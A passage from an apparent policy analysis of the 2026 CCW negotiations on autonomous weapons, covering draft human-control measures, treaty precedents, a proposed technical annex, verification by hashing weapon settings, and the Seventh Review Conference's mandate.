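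China found the references to scale, duration and geographical scope "quite limiting" and wanted to keep only the types of targets. It argued that whether a use is legitimate depends on principles such as distinction, which armed forces can satisfy in different ways in different battles. But a limit on target types alone would not rule out attacking a military radar beside a hospital. The text also sets no numerical limits, so it already allows for the differences between battles that concerned China.

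A bigger problem is that a commander can set limits on area and duration, such as "one province, for one month", that are too wide to achieve anything. The December text addressed this by tying the limits to their purpose. Those responsible had to be able to adequately anticipate and control the weapon's effects, "including by" restricting the scale of the operation, so a limit that did not help them do so would do little to meet this requirement.

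Limits can also fail technically. If a munition depends on satellite navigation to stay inside its area, an enemy who jams the signal may send it outside. The commander's limit depends on how the weapon behaves when it can no longer determine its position, so engineers need to test that case too.

### Military objectives by nature

The ICRC wanted a much tighter limit on targets. Under Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, an object can be a military objective because of its nature, location, purpose or use. A tank is a military objective by nature. A bridge may be one because of its location, a ferry because the enemy intends to move troops on it, and a school because soldiers are using it as a headquarters.

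In its August working paper, the ICRC proposed a new paragraph, 36(b) bis, that would restrict autonomous weapons to attacking military objectives by nature. It gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. The bus is a lawful target only while it is carrying soldiers, but it may look the same to a sensor afterwards. A missile or a warship very rarely becomes a civilian object between the weapon's launch and its strike. The restriction therefore matters most for weapons that search for a long time, because the commander cannot assume that a bus will still be a military objective hours later.

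The ICRC says that earlier rolling texts contained this restriction, citing paragraph 7E of December's Box III. But that paragraph restricted use to "military objects", which is not quite the same. A government could argue that a bus full of soldiers is a military object while they are on board. Restoring the December wording would therefore leave out the part of the ICRC's proposal that most limits the weapons' use.

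One objection is that the restriction gives an advantage to an enemy who moves troops in buses and pick-up trucks. An army could still attack those vehicles, but a person would have to select each one. Where jamming prevents this, the army would be at a real disadvantage. The restriction could also make autonomous weapons nearly useless against armed groups, which may own few vehicles that are military by nature. Supporters of the restriction might not regard that as a drawback, because telling fighters from civilians is especially hard in wars against such groups.

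The restriction would not prevent every error. A weapon could still attack a military ambulance, which is protected even if it looks like any other army lorry to a radar, or a lorry that a family bought from the army. The ICRC reasonably claims only a "significantly lower risk". The restriction would change almost nothing for the frigate and the radar hunter, as both already look for military equipment. It would be a sensible requirement for any weapon that searches for its own targets.

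### Changes to the mission

If a weapon can widen its own search or add new kinds of target, it may carry out a different mission from the one its commander assessed. The December text required that the system be unable to significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". The quoted phrase covers cases where the instruction "attack tanks" stays the same but learning changes what the software classifies as a tank.

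By 1 September the draft ruled out such changes unless a person made or authorised them. China worried that this would lead to constant human control and exclude authorisation in advance. Israel wanted to prohibit only modifications that would violate IHL, because lawful updates might take place within legal and technical constraints that people had set beforehand.

Israel's wording would defeat the purpose of the rule. If a munition extended its search from one valley to a second that nobody had assessed, and happened to hit only tanks there, it would be difficult to show a violation of IHL. There is a simpler solution to the legitimate part of the Israeli and Chinese concern. On 4 September, according to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye said it understood paragraph 36(d) to permit autonomous functions, including for navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a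 person had already authorised. On that reading, a commander could assess both valleys before launch and authorise the munition to search the second if it found nothing in the first.

Self-protection needs more care than navigation. Türkiye did not specify whether it meant evading fire or returning it. A drone that dives to avoid gunfire is still on the same mission, but one that shoots back engages a new target, who may be a frightened farmer with a rifle.

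It is also unclear how big a change must be before a person has to authorise it. According to the United Nations transcript, the Chair replaced "substantially" with "material" on 3 September because he thought the old word had "a certain level of unhelpful ambiguity", but the new word is hardly clearer. A workable test would be whether the commander would have had to reassess the attack if she had known about the change. By that test, a new search area is material even if it is small, but a new route over the same empty hills is not.

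The requirement seems to have been weakened in the final hours. Türkiye's statement shows that a paragraph on mission parameters was still in the text shortly before adoption, but Norway later regretted the loss of the requirement for human authorisation. The group may have moved towards Israel's wording or removed the provision. Either way, the 2026 elements leave a gap for any weapon whose software can revise its task.

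### Stopping the weapon

The ability to stop a weapon lets people respond when circumstances change or the weapon malfunctions. The December text allowed for this through timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism by which the weapon destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself. The sixty-second desert munition would have met this version. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement delivered on 1 September, describes the July requirement as the ability to "deactivate or neutralize" the weapon, which leaves it less clear whether a timer is enough.

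Ukraine told the GGE that one of the measures had parallels going back to the Hague Conventions of 1907. It probably meant the convention on naval mines, which permits drifting contact mines only if they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. So States have agreed before on the maximum time an uncontrolled weapon may stay dangerous. A single time limit was easier to choose for drifting mines, which have one target profile and always operate at sea, than it would be for autonomous weapons, which range from interceptors to swarms.

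Finland noted that an autonomous weapon's onboard software can abort an attack at any point, even when a person no longer can. That could save lives, but it is a poor substitute for a human check. If the software has mistaken a bus for a troop carrier, it probably won't catch the mistake and abort. An automatic abort is more useful for conditions the weapon can measure reliably, such as leaving its area or running out of time.

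An off switch creates risks of its own. An enemy could disable the weapon by imitating the shutdown command, so armed forces have to protect the link that carries it. They also have to decide what the weapon does when the link fails. If a drone keeps attacking after it loses contact, jamming the link makes the off switch useless.

### Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable

Unlike the other requirements, these four describe the technology. Delegations never agreed on how to define them. Roughly, a weapon is *predictable* if its users can tell in advance how it will behave in given conditions, and *reliable* if it consistently works as intended. It is *traceable* if investigators can reconstruct what it did and who made the decisions that led to it. It is *explainable* if someone can give an understandable reason why it selected one object rather than another.

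A weapon can have some of these qualities without the others. One that attacked every white van would be perfectly predictable but unfit for use. Another might select the right target 99 times in 100, even though nobody could tell which conditions caused the errors.

The December rolling text contains none of the four terms, although Brazil complained that the group had removed terms found in every earlier version. It required States to ensure that people understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations through testing, guidance and training. The July draft included all four terms in paragraph 39(c). On 3 September the Chair kept that part of the text and added clarifications, while acknowledging that some delegations did not regard the terms as agreed under IHL. The adopted report does not contain them, so the group must have removed them in the last day and a half.

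According to the Chair, the report still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. Stop Killer Robots argues that adequate understanding depends on all four of the deleted qualities. If so, a government would have to restore most of what the group removed to meet that requirement.

Predictability and reliability seem right as minimum requirements. A commander can't anticipate a weapon's effects in snow without knowing how it behaves there and how often its sensor fails. Explainability is harder to defend as a minimum. An operator with seconds to act cannot read an explanation, and software may produce a plausible reason that has little to do with how it made the choice. A commander would usually learn more from extensive tests in similar conditions.

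Traceability is the most serious loss, because the requirement to understand a weapon's effects does not replace it. It is mainly useful after an attack. The December text also required States to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating incidents that may involve violations of IHL, but an investigator can do little without a record of the target profile, the limits and the software version. A munition usually destroys its memory when it explodes, but the attacker can save all the settings before launch without a communications link. This would be a modest requirement for even the simplest weapon.

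### A floor or a menu

The ICRC considers all these measures compulsory and said that Egypt had also opposed weakening them or presenting them as optional. It argued that the measures demand little, noting that those on limits and deactivation already contained the word "can", so a user must be able to limit or deactivate the weapon but need not do so in every attack. The ICRC added that the measures reflect how armed forces already use weapons, including autonomous ones.

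Bangladesh wanted clear obligations, and Colombia described the measures as a list that States should follow. Pakistan also would have preferred a mandatory text and rejected a menu from which States could choose at their convenience. Since others would not accept a mandatory text, it asked the group not to make the measures optional either.

By contrast, Finland supported the list as examples of possible measures. Israel wanted to replace "including inter alia" with "with, for example", and said South Korea and the United States shared its view that States need not take all the listed measures in every situation.

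Canada holds that the measures are neither existing nor cumulative obligations. It is at least partly right that they are not existing obligations, since no IHL treaty requires every autonomous weapon to have an off switch. But a new instrument could still include such a requirement, because its purpose may be to add obligations. Canada's second claim, that a State need not apply all the measures together, is reasonable for particular techniques. It is much less reasonable for the purposes behind them, because a short search cannot compensate for a target profile that nobody has assessed.

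Israel was also concerned about continuous control. It thought the Chair's words "provided they determine" might require a human determination in each specific use, even though people can exercise control through measures they take beforehand. The United Kingdom did not make that objection in the debate on 1 September, but it warned against focusing on responsibility at a single point in the weapon's life cycle and wanted to recognise measures that apply to the system itself as well as to the manner and environment of its use.

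These concerns are weak objections to the measures themselves. A commander can assess the attack, set its limits and lock the software before launch, and under the December wording a timer could stop the attack. Denmark held both positions, saying that the use of an autonomous weapon always requires some human involvement, though not constant direct control.

None of the known wording settles the matter in the ICRC's favour. Even the December text said only that States "should" ensure control through measures such as these. Before adoption, Türkiye listed paragraphs in which "must" appeared, and paragraph 36 was not among them. The omission is weak evidence because the list was not exhaustive, but it suggests that the group adopted the measures without making them obligatory.

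### One list for three weapons

If the ICRC is right that the same requirements can apply to every weapon while their details vary, very different weapons should be able to meet a single list. The table below applies one such list to the three example weapons. Its requirements are based on the purpose of each measure, so a timer can replace an off switch where it serves the same purpose. The drones appear twice, once over a walled army depot at the edge of the town and once over its streets. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

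| Common minimum | Frigate on the open sea | Radar hunter over empty hills | Drones over the depot | Drones over the streets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A responsible person can assess the possible attacks | Captain checks air and sea traffic first | Commander relies on a fresh survey that found no civilians | Commander knows the layout and who works there | No; nobody knows what traffic the drones will meet |
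| Target types are limited | Objects with the speed and path of an anti-ship missile | Signals of two military radars | One model of tank | "Military vehicles", including lorries that civilians also drive |
| Time and area are limited | 20 minutes, 10 km around the ship | 50 minutes including the flight there, 8 km by 8 km | 10 minutes, inside the wall | 6 hours, the whole town |
| Number of attacks is limited | 24, the ship's full stock of interceptors | 1, because the munition destroys itself | 6, then a new authorisation | 20, one for each drone |
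| The weapon cannot widen its own mission | Crew has locked the settings | Settings are fixed at launch | Drones share positions but cannot add targets | Settings are locked |
| The attack can stop in time | Operator switches off if an aircraft approaches | Timer destroys the munition | Operator can recall the drones; they also leave if the link fails | One operator has an off switch and 20 video feeds |
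| Users understand the weapon and keep a record | Sea trials; ship's log | Tests with decoy signals; saved settings | Tests with similar vehicles; video | Tests only on a range without civilian traffic |

The first three uses meet the minimum with different measures. The frigate relies on its surroundings, a narrow target profile and a crew that can switch the system off. Its limit of 24 attacks restricts almost nothing, which is acceptable because the other limits leave few things it could hit by mistake. The radar hunter has no link to its operators, so its commander has to exercise all control before launch and accept a short search. At the depot, an operator has to watch because lorries may drive in, and the system needs a new authorisation after six attacks in case the software has started to mistake lorries for tanks.

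Using the same drones over the streets does not meet the minimum requirements, but a government could describe that use in a way that seems to satisfy the whole list. A commander signs the order, and there are limits on targets, time, area and number. The settings are locked and there is an off switch. But nobody can anticipate which vehicles the drones will attack or prevent a bad strike in time. A text that listed the measures without their purpose would allow this use.

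The army can bring the drones back within the minimum by confining them to places like the depot, or by having a person approve each strike in the streets, with enough time and information to refuse. Drones that need this approval would no longer be autonomous weapons, so the list would not apply to them, although IHL still would.

The entries in each column also depend on one another. If the radar hunter's commander allowed nine hours, as State B did, her entries for assessing and stopping the attack would no longer meet the minimum either, even though she had changed only one number.

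## How the CCW could set minimum standards without one control model

Even a nine-hour search has a time limit, so a text has to tie the limit to its purpose without setting one figure for every weapon. The Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* records that the GGE worked from 2024 to 2026 under instructions to take into account "the example of existing Protocols within the Convention". Those protocols, and some treaties outside the CCW, show how very different devices can meet one standard.

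### How earlier treaties did it

Article 1 of the 1907 Hague Convention VIII requires drifting mines to become harmless within an hour, anchored mines as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes once they have missed. A one-hour limit would be pointless for a torpedo, which runs for minutes, and would rule out anchored mines that guard a harbour for months. But all three rules have the same purpose, to keep a weapon from staying dangerous once it no longer fits the plan of the people who released it.

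The convention is much looser about mines that stay on their moorings. Article 3 requires belligerents to take every possible precaution to protect peaceful shipping and to do their utmost to make such mines harmless within a limited time, but it does not specify how long.

The CCW's amended mines protocol of 1996 sets numerical standards in a Technical Annex. An anti-personnel mine must produce a signal in a common mine detector at least as strong as that from a single 8-gram piece of iron. The mine need not contain iron, as long as some material or device produces the signal. For anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery, no more than 10 per cent may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and with a back-up mechanism, no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days.

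The same protocol lets armies choose between technology and supervision. Soldiers may lay anti-personnel mines by hand without these timers if they mark the area, fence civilians out and have military personnel monitor it. With mines that spray fragments in one direction, they may skip the fence for up to 72 hours if the unit that laid the mines stays nearby and keeps civilians away. This is probably the best precedent for human control, because it lets armies address the same danger with either a timer or a guard.

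Protocol IV, on blinding lasers, takes a two-tier approach in a few lines. It bans the use and transfer of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to unenhanced vision, even if blinding is only one of their combat functions. For other military lasers, such as rangefinders, States must take feasible precautions against blinding people, including training. The drafters did not set a power limit, which might have banned useful lasers, but a manufacturer can still try to get around the ban by describing its product as a weapon against cameras. A purpose test would work less well for autonomous weapons, because new software can give a drone a purpose its designers never intended. The ICRC's phrase "designed or used" partly addresses this by also covering use.

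The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions already sets technical minimums, through a narrow exemption, for something very close to an autonomous weapon. The treaty bans munitions that release explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. Article 2 exempts such a munition only if it contains fewer than ten submunitions and each of them weighs more than four kilograms, is designed to detect and engage a single target object, and has both electronic self-destruction and electronic self-deactivation. Germany considers that its SMArt 155 artillery shell meets these conditions. The shell releases two submunitions that search for armoured vehicles as they fall.

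Like China's proposal, the cluster munitions treaty lists five conditions, but it uses them to define which weapons are exempt from the ban, not which are banned. A munition that meets only four is therefore still banned, whereas a weapon with only four of the features in China's proposal would not be. Drafters who want a cumulative list should use it to define what is allowed.

### What carries over to human control

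Figures for human control do not carry over from one setting to another as easily as technical standards for mines do. Eight grams of iron produce much the same signal in any field, and a timer that works in one valley will probably work in the next. But the share of false targets that crews reject on a test range, even if it is nine out of ten, is a poor guide to how many they would reject in a town at night, after twelve hours on duty.

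A numerical standard can still help if it fixes how reliably a weapon must stop attacking and leaves the time limit to the commander. The mines protocol fixes both when a mine must stop working and how reliably it must do so. A text on autonomous weapons might instead require that no more than one munition in a thousand can still attack after the time limit its commander has set, whether that is ten minutes or four hours. Engineers could test this with about 3,000 trials. If none failed, they would have 95 per cent confidence that the true failure rate is below one in a thousand. They could run many of the trials on a bench without firing anything.

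No similar test can show that the commander chose a sensible limit, so the text needs to state a purpose and make somebody answerable for the choice. The cluster munitions treaty is again a useful example, because its exemption covers munitions that have the listed features "in order to avoid indiscriminate area effects" and the risks from unexploded submunitions. Parties can cite that purpose when they argue about a borderline design, but a munition that fails any of the criteria is not exempt, even if it serves the purpose.

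### A possible design

A CCW instrument could state its redlines and minimum principles in the main text, without numerical limits. One principle would be that a weapon may attack only within the time, area and conditions for which its users can assess the possible attacks.

An annex would set out measures for different classes of weapon. The classes should be based on features that affect control, such as whether anyone can contact the weapon after launch, how quickly it has to act and what its target profile represents. The entry for munitions that nobody can contact might require a reliable cut-off, a survey recent enough to cover the whole search, and a saved copy of the settings. A State could replace one of these measures with another that served the purpose at least as well, as the mines protocol allows with fences and timers, but it would have to report and explain the substitution.

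If the annex set no requirements for a weapon that fit none of its entries, companies would have a reason to build weapons that fell between the classes. It would be better to apply a general list of measures in full to any such weapon until the parties agreed on an entry for it. This default would be milder than Amoroso and Tamburrini's because it would not require a person to select or approve every target.

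The annex could be binding, like the one on mines, or voluntary. Protocol V, which the CCW's parties adopted in 2003 on unexploded and abandoned munitions, has binding articles and a Technical Annex of "suggested best practice" that States follow voluntarily. A duty to comply or explain would fall between the two, letting a State depart from the annex if it gave its reasons.

Each party would also report every year which classes of weapon it had reviewed, which measures it had replaced and how often it had granted waivers. Parties to the amended mines protocol already report annually, including on the steps they have taken to meet its technical requirements. They have never had to publish the location of a minefield they are still using, and reports on autonomous weapons could similarly omit anything that would help an enemy in a current operation.

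The parties would need to revise the annex more often than the main text. Under the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention's procedure for technical changes to its annexes, a change recommended by the Executive Council takes effect unless a State objects within 90 days. A similar procedure would not remove the veto, because one objection can still send the matter to a conference, but States would have to object openly and could not block a change just by failing to reply.

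#### A weapon the drafters did not foresee

Suppose a navy builds a capsule that lies on the seabed outside an enemy port for six months, drifts with the currents, and releases a torpedo when its software recognises a particular class of frigate. The annex has no entry for it, because the drafters were thinking about drones. The amended mines protocol doesn't cover it either, since it excludes anti-ship mines at sea, and nor would a ban on targeting people.

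The main text would still apply, and the navy could not meet it by setting a six-month limit, because a merchant ship with similar engines might pass in that time, or the two governments might agree on a ceasefire in the fourth month. If the capsule could not receive a signal about the ceasefire, it would then sink a frigate while the ceasefire was in force.

The navy could keep the capsule dormant until it received a coded sound signal that armed it for twelve hours. An officer would check the shipping traffic before sending the signal, and the navy would need to be able to assess possible attacks over only those twelve hours instead of six months. Alternatively, the capsule could stay armed but shut down unless it received a renewal every day. After a ceasefire, it could then stay armed for up to 24 hours if the shutdown signal failed to reach it. The daily renewal would provide no human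 control if a computer on shore sent it automatically.

In this example, compliance depends on when the period begins, which the principle does not define. If it begins when the crew lays the capsule, neither version complies, but if it begins when someone arms the capsule, both might. The drafters would have to define the period as the time during which the weapon can attack without a further human decision. The design could then cover the capsule before the parties had written an entry for it, which a list of maximum flight times could not do.

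### Could anyone check compliance?

The CCW has no inspectors. The parties to its amended mines protocol report to one another and consult if a question arises. The 1997 mine-ban treaty also lets its parties send a fact-finding mission of up to nine experts, who can look for mines in a warehouse or a field. Experts would learn much less from inspecting a drone in a warehouse, because its owner could change the target profile after the visit.

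Some requirements for autonomous weapons are fairly easy to check. Inspectors could test whether a cut-off works, whether a munition has a communications link, and whether an automatic gun fires at a dummy that looks like a person. Establishing which settings a weapon had used in an attack would be harder, and showing that a commander had seriously assessed them would be hardest.

An army could use cryptography to preserve evidence of its weapons' settings without disclosing them in advance. A program can compute a short code, called a hash, from any file. Changing the file changes the hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash alone. The army could save every weapon's settings before launch and deposit only the hashes with an outside body. If an investigation began later, the army would hand over the relevant file, and investigators could use the hash to check that nobody had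 altered it. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a system along these lines for ICRAC in 2013. Such a system would partly answer Türkiye's concern about source code, because the army would disclose a file only if someone had a reason to investigate a particular attack.

But a hash proves only that a file has not changed, not that the weapon used those settings or that the officer who signed them had read them. An army could also deposit no hash for an attack it wanted to hide. The number of deposits might reveal how many attacks it was planning, unless it deposited hashes in batches that included some for dummy files.

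States could verify much of the hardware, some of the records and very little of the human judgement. They also cannot verify that a commander weighed civilian harm properly under the proportionality rule, so this difficulty is not a reason to do without a minimum. But it limits what a minimum can achieve between rivals. A government that already intends to restrain its own forces can use an unverified standard to train them and judge their mistakes. But one that will hold back only if its enemy does needs evidence of the enemy's restraint, which is easier to get for fences and timers than for human control. States that want mutual restraint should therefore rely as much as possible on requirements that leave physical traces.

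### What the Review Conference decided

The Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November 2026 with an argument about procedure. According to *من يقرر إطلاق النار؟* in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, Russia objected to the agenda and wanted the European Union and other observers to make all their statements in one session at the end of the week. The president suspended the opening meeting soon after it began. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) reported that Russia had similarly refused to confirm the rules of procedure for the 2024 annual meeting without restrictions on observers, and that the parties ended up meeting informally. The 2026 dispute led to the cancellation of some formal meetings and, according to Anews, prevented the conference from formally reviewing the Convention and its protocols.

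Seven States (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed negotiating a protocol that would ban some categories of autonomous weapon, restrict the development and use of others, and keep people responsible for the use of force. They wanted to finish the negotiations within a year, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Россия не сняла возражений*, a Ukrainian report based on The Guardian's coverage. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026), a Reuters report.

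The United States proposed a five-year window to discuss non-binding guidelines, according to KIOS's *Killer robots* (2026), a report on a US public radio station's website. Diplomats told The Guardian that the US delegation sought a statement everyone could accept, while the Russians deliberately dragged out the talks. The diplomats may have had their own reasons for blaming Russia, but several outlets independently reported Russia's procedural objections.

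According to RBC-Ukraine, Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye preferred a non-binding agreement, while China, Ukraine and Iran supported a new protocol or were prepared to support one. The division was therefore not simply between major powers and everyone else.

The president announced the compromise, which Peru helped to broker, early on 21 November. It gives the experts 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus. The instrument is to address how IHL applies to autonomous weapons and how States should implement that law, along with other possible measures. In 2028 the experts are to recommend its legal form. According to Yeni Safak, the president said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate".

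#### What "elaborate" commits States to

The 2026 mandate is more progress than its disputed verb suggests. The same verb appeared in 2021, when the previous Review Conference told the experts to "consider proposals and elaborate" possible measures, as Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) reported. That mandate covered only ten days of meetings in 2022, and a US representative called it "a dream mandate" because it ruled nothing out, according to Fortune (2021). Three years of work on "elements of an instrument" followed from 2024. The 2026 mandate is for the instrument itself and has a deadline.

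The word "elaborate" does not rule out a treaty either. In 2019 the UN General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and States adopted that convention in 2024. But the Assembly had said in advance that the result would be a convention, and the CCW's parties made no such statement.

The reference to IHL may matter more than the verb. A government that thinks existing law is sufficient can argue that an instrument on applying IHL should only explain that law. It can also object that a ban on targeting people, if based on human dignity, falls outside the instrument's subject. Supporters of the ban would have to rely on the phrase "other possible measures", or on the ICRC's argument that autonomous weapons that target people create a significant risk of IHL violations.

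Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but also a glass "half full or half empty", according to Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). She urged governments to start work as early as the following Monday. The ICRC regretted the lack of an immediate negotiating mandate. Cordula Droege, a senior ICRC official, said the organisation was asking for a treaty of "red lines that should never be crossed", not a ban on all autonomous weapons, according to The News International's *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns*.

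Campaigners were harsher about the mandate, which Stop Killer Robots called "watered-down" and another campaigner called a "nothing burger". Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch said that States can agree on a treaty in 15 months. The cluster munitions treaty took about that long from its first conference in Oslo to its adoption. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters that the result was disappointing but "could have been much worse". That seems fair, since the American proposal would have taken until 2031 and aimed only at guidelines.

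### Protocol, declaration or both

A CCW protocol enters into force six months after twenty States have consented to be bound by it. A party that wants to leave must give a year's notice, and if it is in an armed conflict when the year ends, it remains bound until the conflict is over. This restriction is important for a rule on human control because a government is most likely to want to drop such a rule during a war.

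Governments can join a political declaration quickly, often without asking their parliaments, and can abandon it just as quickly. More than fifty States have endorsed the declaration on responsible military use of AI that the United States launched in 2023. A declaration can still change what armed forces do if ministries write it into their manuals, but a later government can rewrite them.

| | Protocol | Political declaration | Mix |
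|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it commits | States that consent, as a matter of law | States that endorse it, politically | Consenting States on the binding part |
| How a State leaves | A year's notice, longer in wartime | At any time | Depends on the part |
| How States update it | Amendment conference | New declaration or statement | Binding part slowly, the rest quickly |
| Main risk | Low standard, or major powers stay out | Promises that governments drop under pressure | Important rules end up in the voluntary part |

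The mix has some support. Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*, published before the final deal, reports that France was seeking backing for a combination of binding and non-binding measures. If the combination was France's fallback, this fits the report that it preferred a non-binding text. The Swiss foreign ministry has said that States will settle the legal form after drafting the text, which leaves room for a mix.

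A mix of binding and voluntary provisions could work well for human control, but its value depends on which provisions States make binding. If the redlines and minimum principles are binding and a voluntary annex offers techniques, States have firm duties and some freedom in how to meet them. A treaty that made a restatement of existing IHL binding and left human control to voluntary guidance would be much easier to negotiate, but it would not require State B to shorten its nine-hour search.

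Leaving the form until last also makes drafting harder. The September report lost its paragraph on transfers because of a dispute over "shall" and "should", and the same dispute could recur throughout the text. The experts could write both verbs in brackets and argue about the substance first. But delegations that fear a binding outcome will probably weaken the substance in case the others later choose "shall".

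### What consensus does to a minimum

Suppose 127 of the CCW's 128 parties would accept a one-hour limit on how long a weapon can search without a further human check, and one insists on nine hours. If they adopt a limit by consensus, it will be nine hours, or a phrase such as "a limited time" that permits nine. Because States consent to each protocol separately, the State that insisted on nine hours can then stay out of the protocol, leaving the other 127 with a standard they didn't want.

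Something like this may have happened in September. RBC-Ukraine reports that the American and Russian delegations spent about 15 hours amending the GGE's text and removed a requirement that a person verify targets AI had selected in advance. Neither government had promised to join a future instrument.

The consensus rule can also protect a high standard. In 2011 the United States, Russia and other large users of cluster munitions supported a CCW protocol that would have banned only those made before 1980. About fifty states refused, because most of them had already accepted the stricter 2008 treaty and thought the protocol would legitimise newer munitions. States that want a strong minimum for human control could refuse a weak one in 2028. Their threat to refuse would be more credible if they had an alternative, as the opponents did in 2011.

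Under Article 8 of the Convention, a single state cannot veto a conference on a new protocol. Any party may propose a protocol, and if a majority of at least eighteen parties agrees, the UN must convene a conference to consider it. With 128 parties, a majority is 65. According to Human Rights Watch, 70 parties supported negotiations by September 2026, so they could probably force a conference to meet if they all asked for one. But they could not make it adopt a protocol. States must adopt new protocols in the same manner as the Convention, which they adopted by consensus in 1980, and the parties have kept to consensus ever since.

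Only the States bound by a protocol may adopt amendments to it, so a State that stayed out could no longer block improvements. This makes a modest protocol more attractive as a first step. The advantage would disappear if a reluctant State joined to keep its veto. An amendment would also bind only the States that accepted it, so parties to the same protocol could have different obligations, as happened after the mines protocol was amended in 1996.

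Regular reviews depend more on political will than on the Convention's text. Article 8 provides for a review only if ten years pass without a conference. The five-year interval comes from the First Review Conference, which said that States should consider holding conferences that often, according to the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016). The parties to the 1907 convention on naval mines had promised to reopen the question within seven years, but the First World War prevented the peace conference that was supposed to do so. An instrument on autonomous weapons should set its own review dates and let the parties review the annex even when they cannot agree on the agenda for anything else.

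### A treaty outside the CCW

Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that States should be prepared to consider another process. Governments negotiated the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions with other willing States after giving up on consensus in the CCW. According to the United Nations transcript, Russia told the preparatory meeting that discussing autonomous weapons in other forums would be counterproductive. Britain called the CCW "uniquely suited" to the work.

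The General Assembly is the most likely alternative. Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) points out that no military power has a veto there, and that 164 States supported its first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, when the CCW had 126 parties. The October 2026 resolution had almost the same support and called for negotiations, whereas a year earlier the Assembly had only asked the CCW's parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations".

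The Arms Trade Treaty shows how States can take a text to the General Assembly when consensus fails. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the treaty at a conference that required consensus. Its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to 3. China abstained but joined the treaty in 2020, so a State that does not support a treaty at first may still join later.

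The three powers outside the mine-ban treaty have not joined the one on cluster munitions either, and one of them, the United States, sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023. States that have joined can also leave. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic States gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the mine-ban treaty because of the threat from Russia, which had never joined it. If Russia stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, its neighbours would face the same pressure, and some of them would be fighting under heavy jamming, where autonomy is most useful.

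The absence of some States matters more for some rules than for others. A requirement to keep records of a weapon's settings places little burden on a careful army and helps it investigate its own mistakes, whatever its enemy does. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people could put that army at a disadvantage against an enemy that uses them, so the ban needs either wider participation or States willing to accept that disadvantage for moral reasons. A group of States working outside the CCW could agree on rules like record-keeping fairly quickly, but would probably lose some members over such a ban.

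States don't have to choose a forum yet. If the experts produce a good text in 2028 and one State blocks it, its supporters could take it to the General Assembly, as the supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty did. They could also restore provisions that were dropped to reach consensus, although each one might lead a country that has the weapons to refuse to sign.
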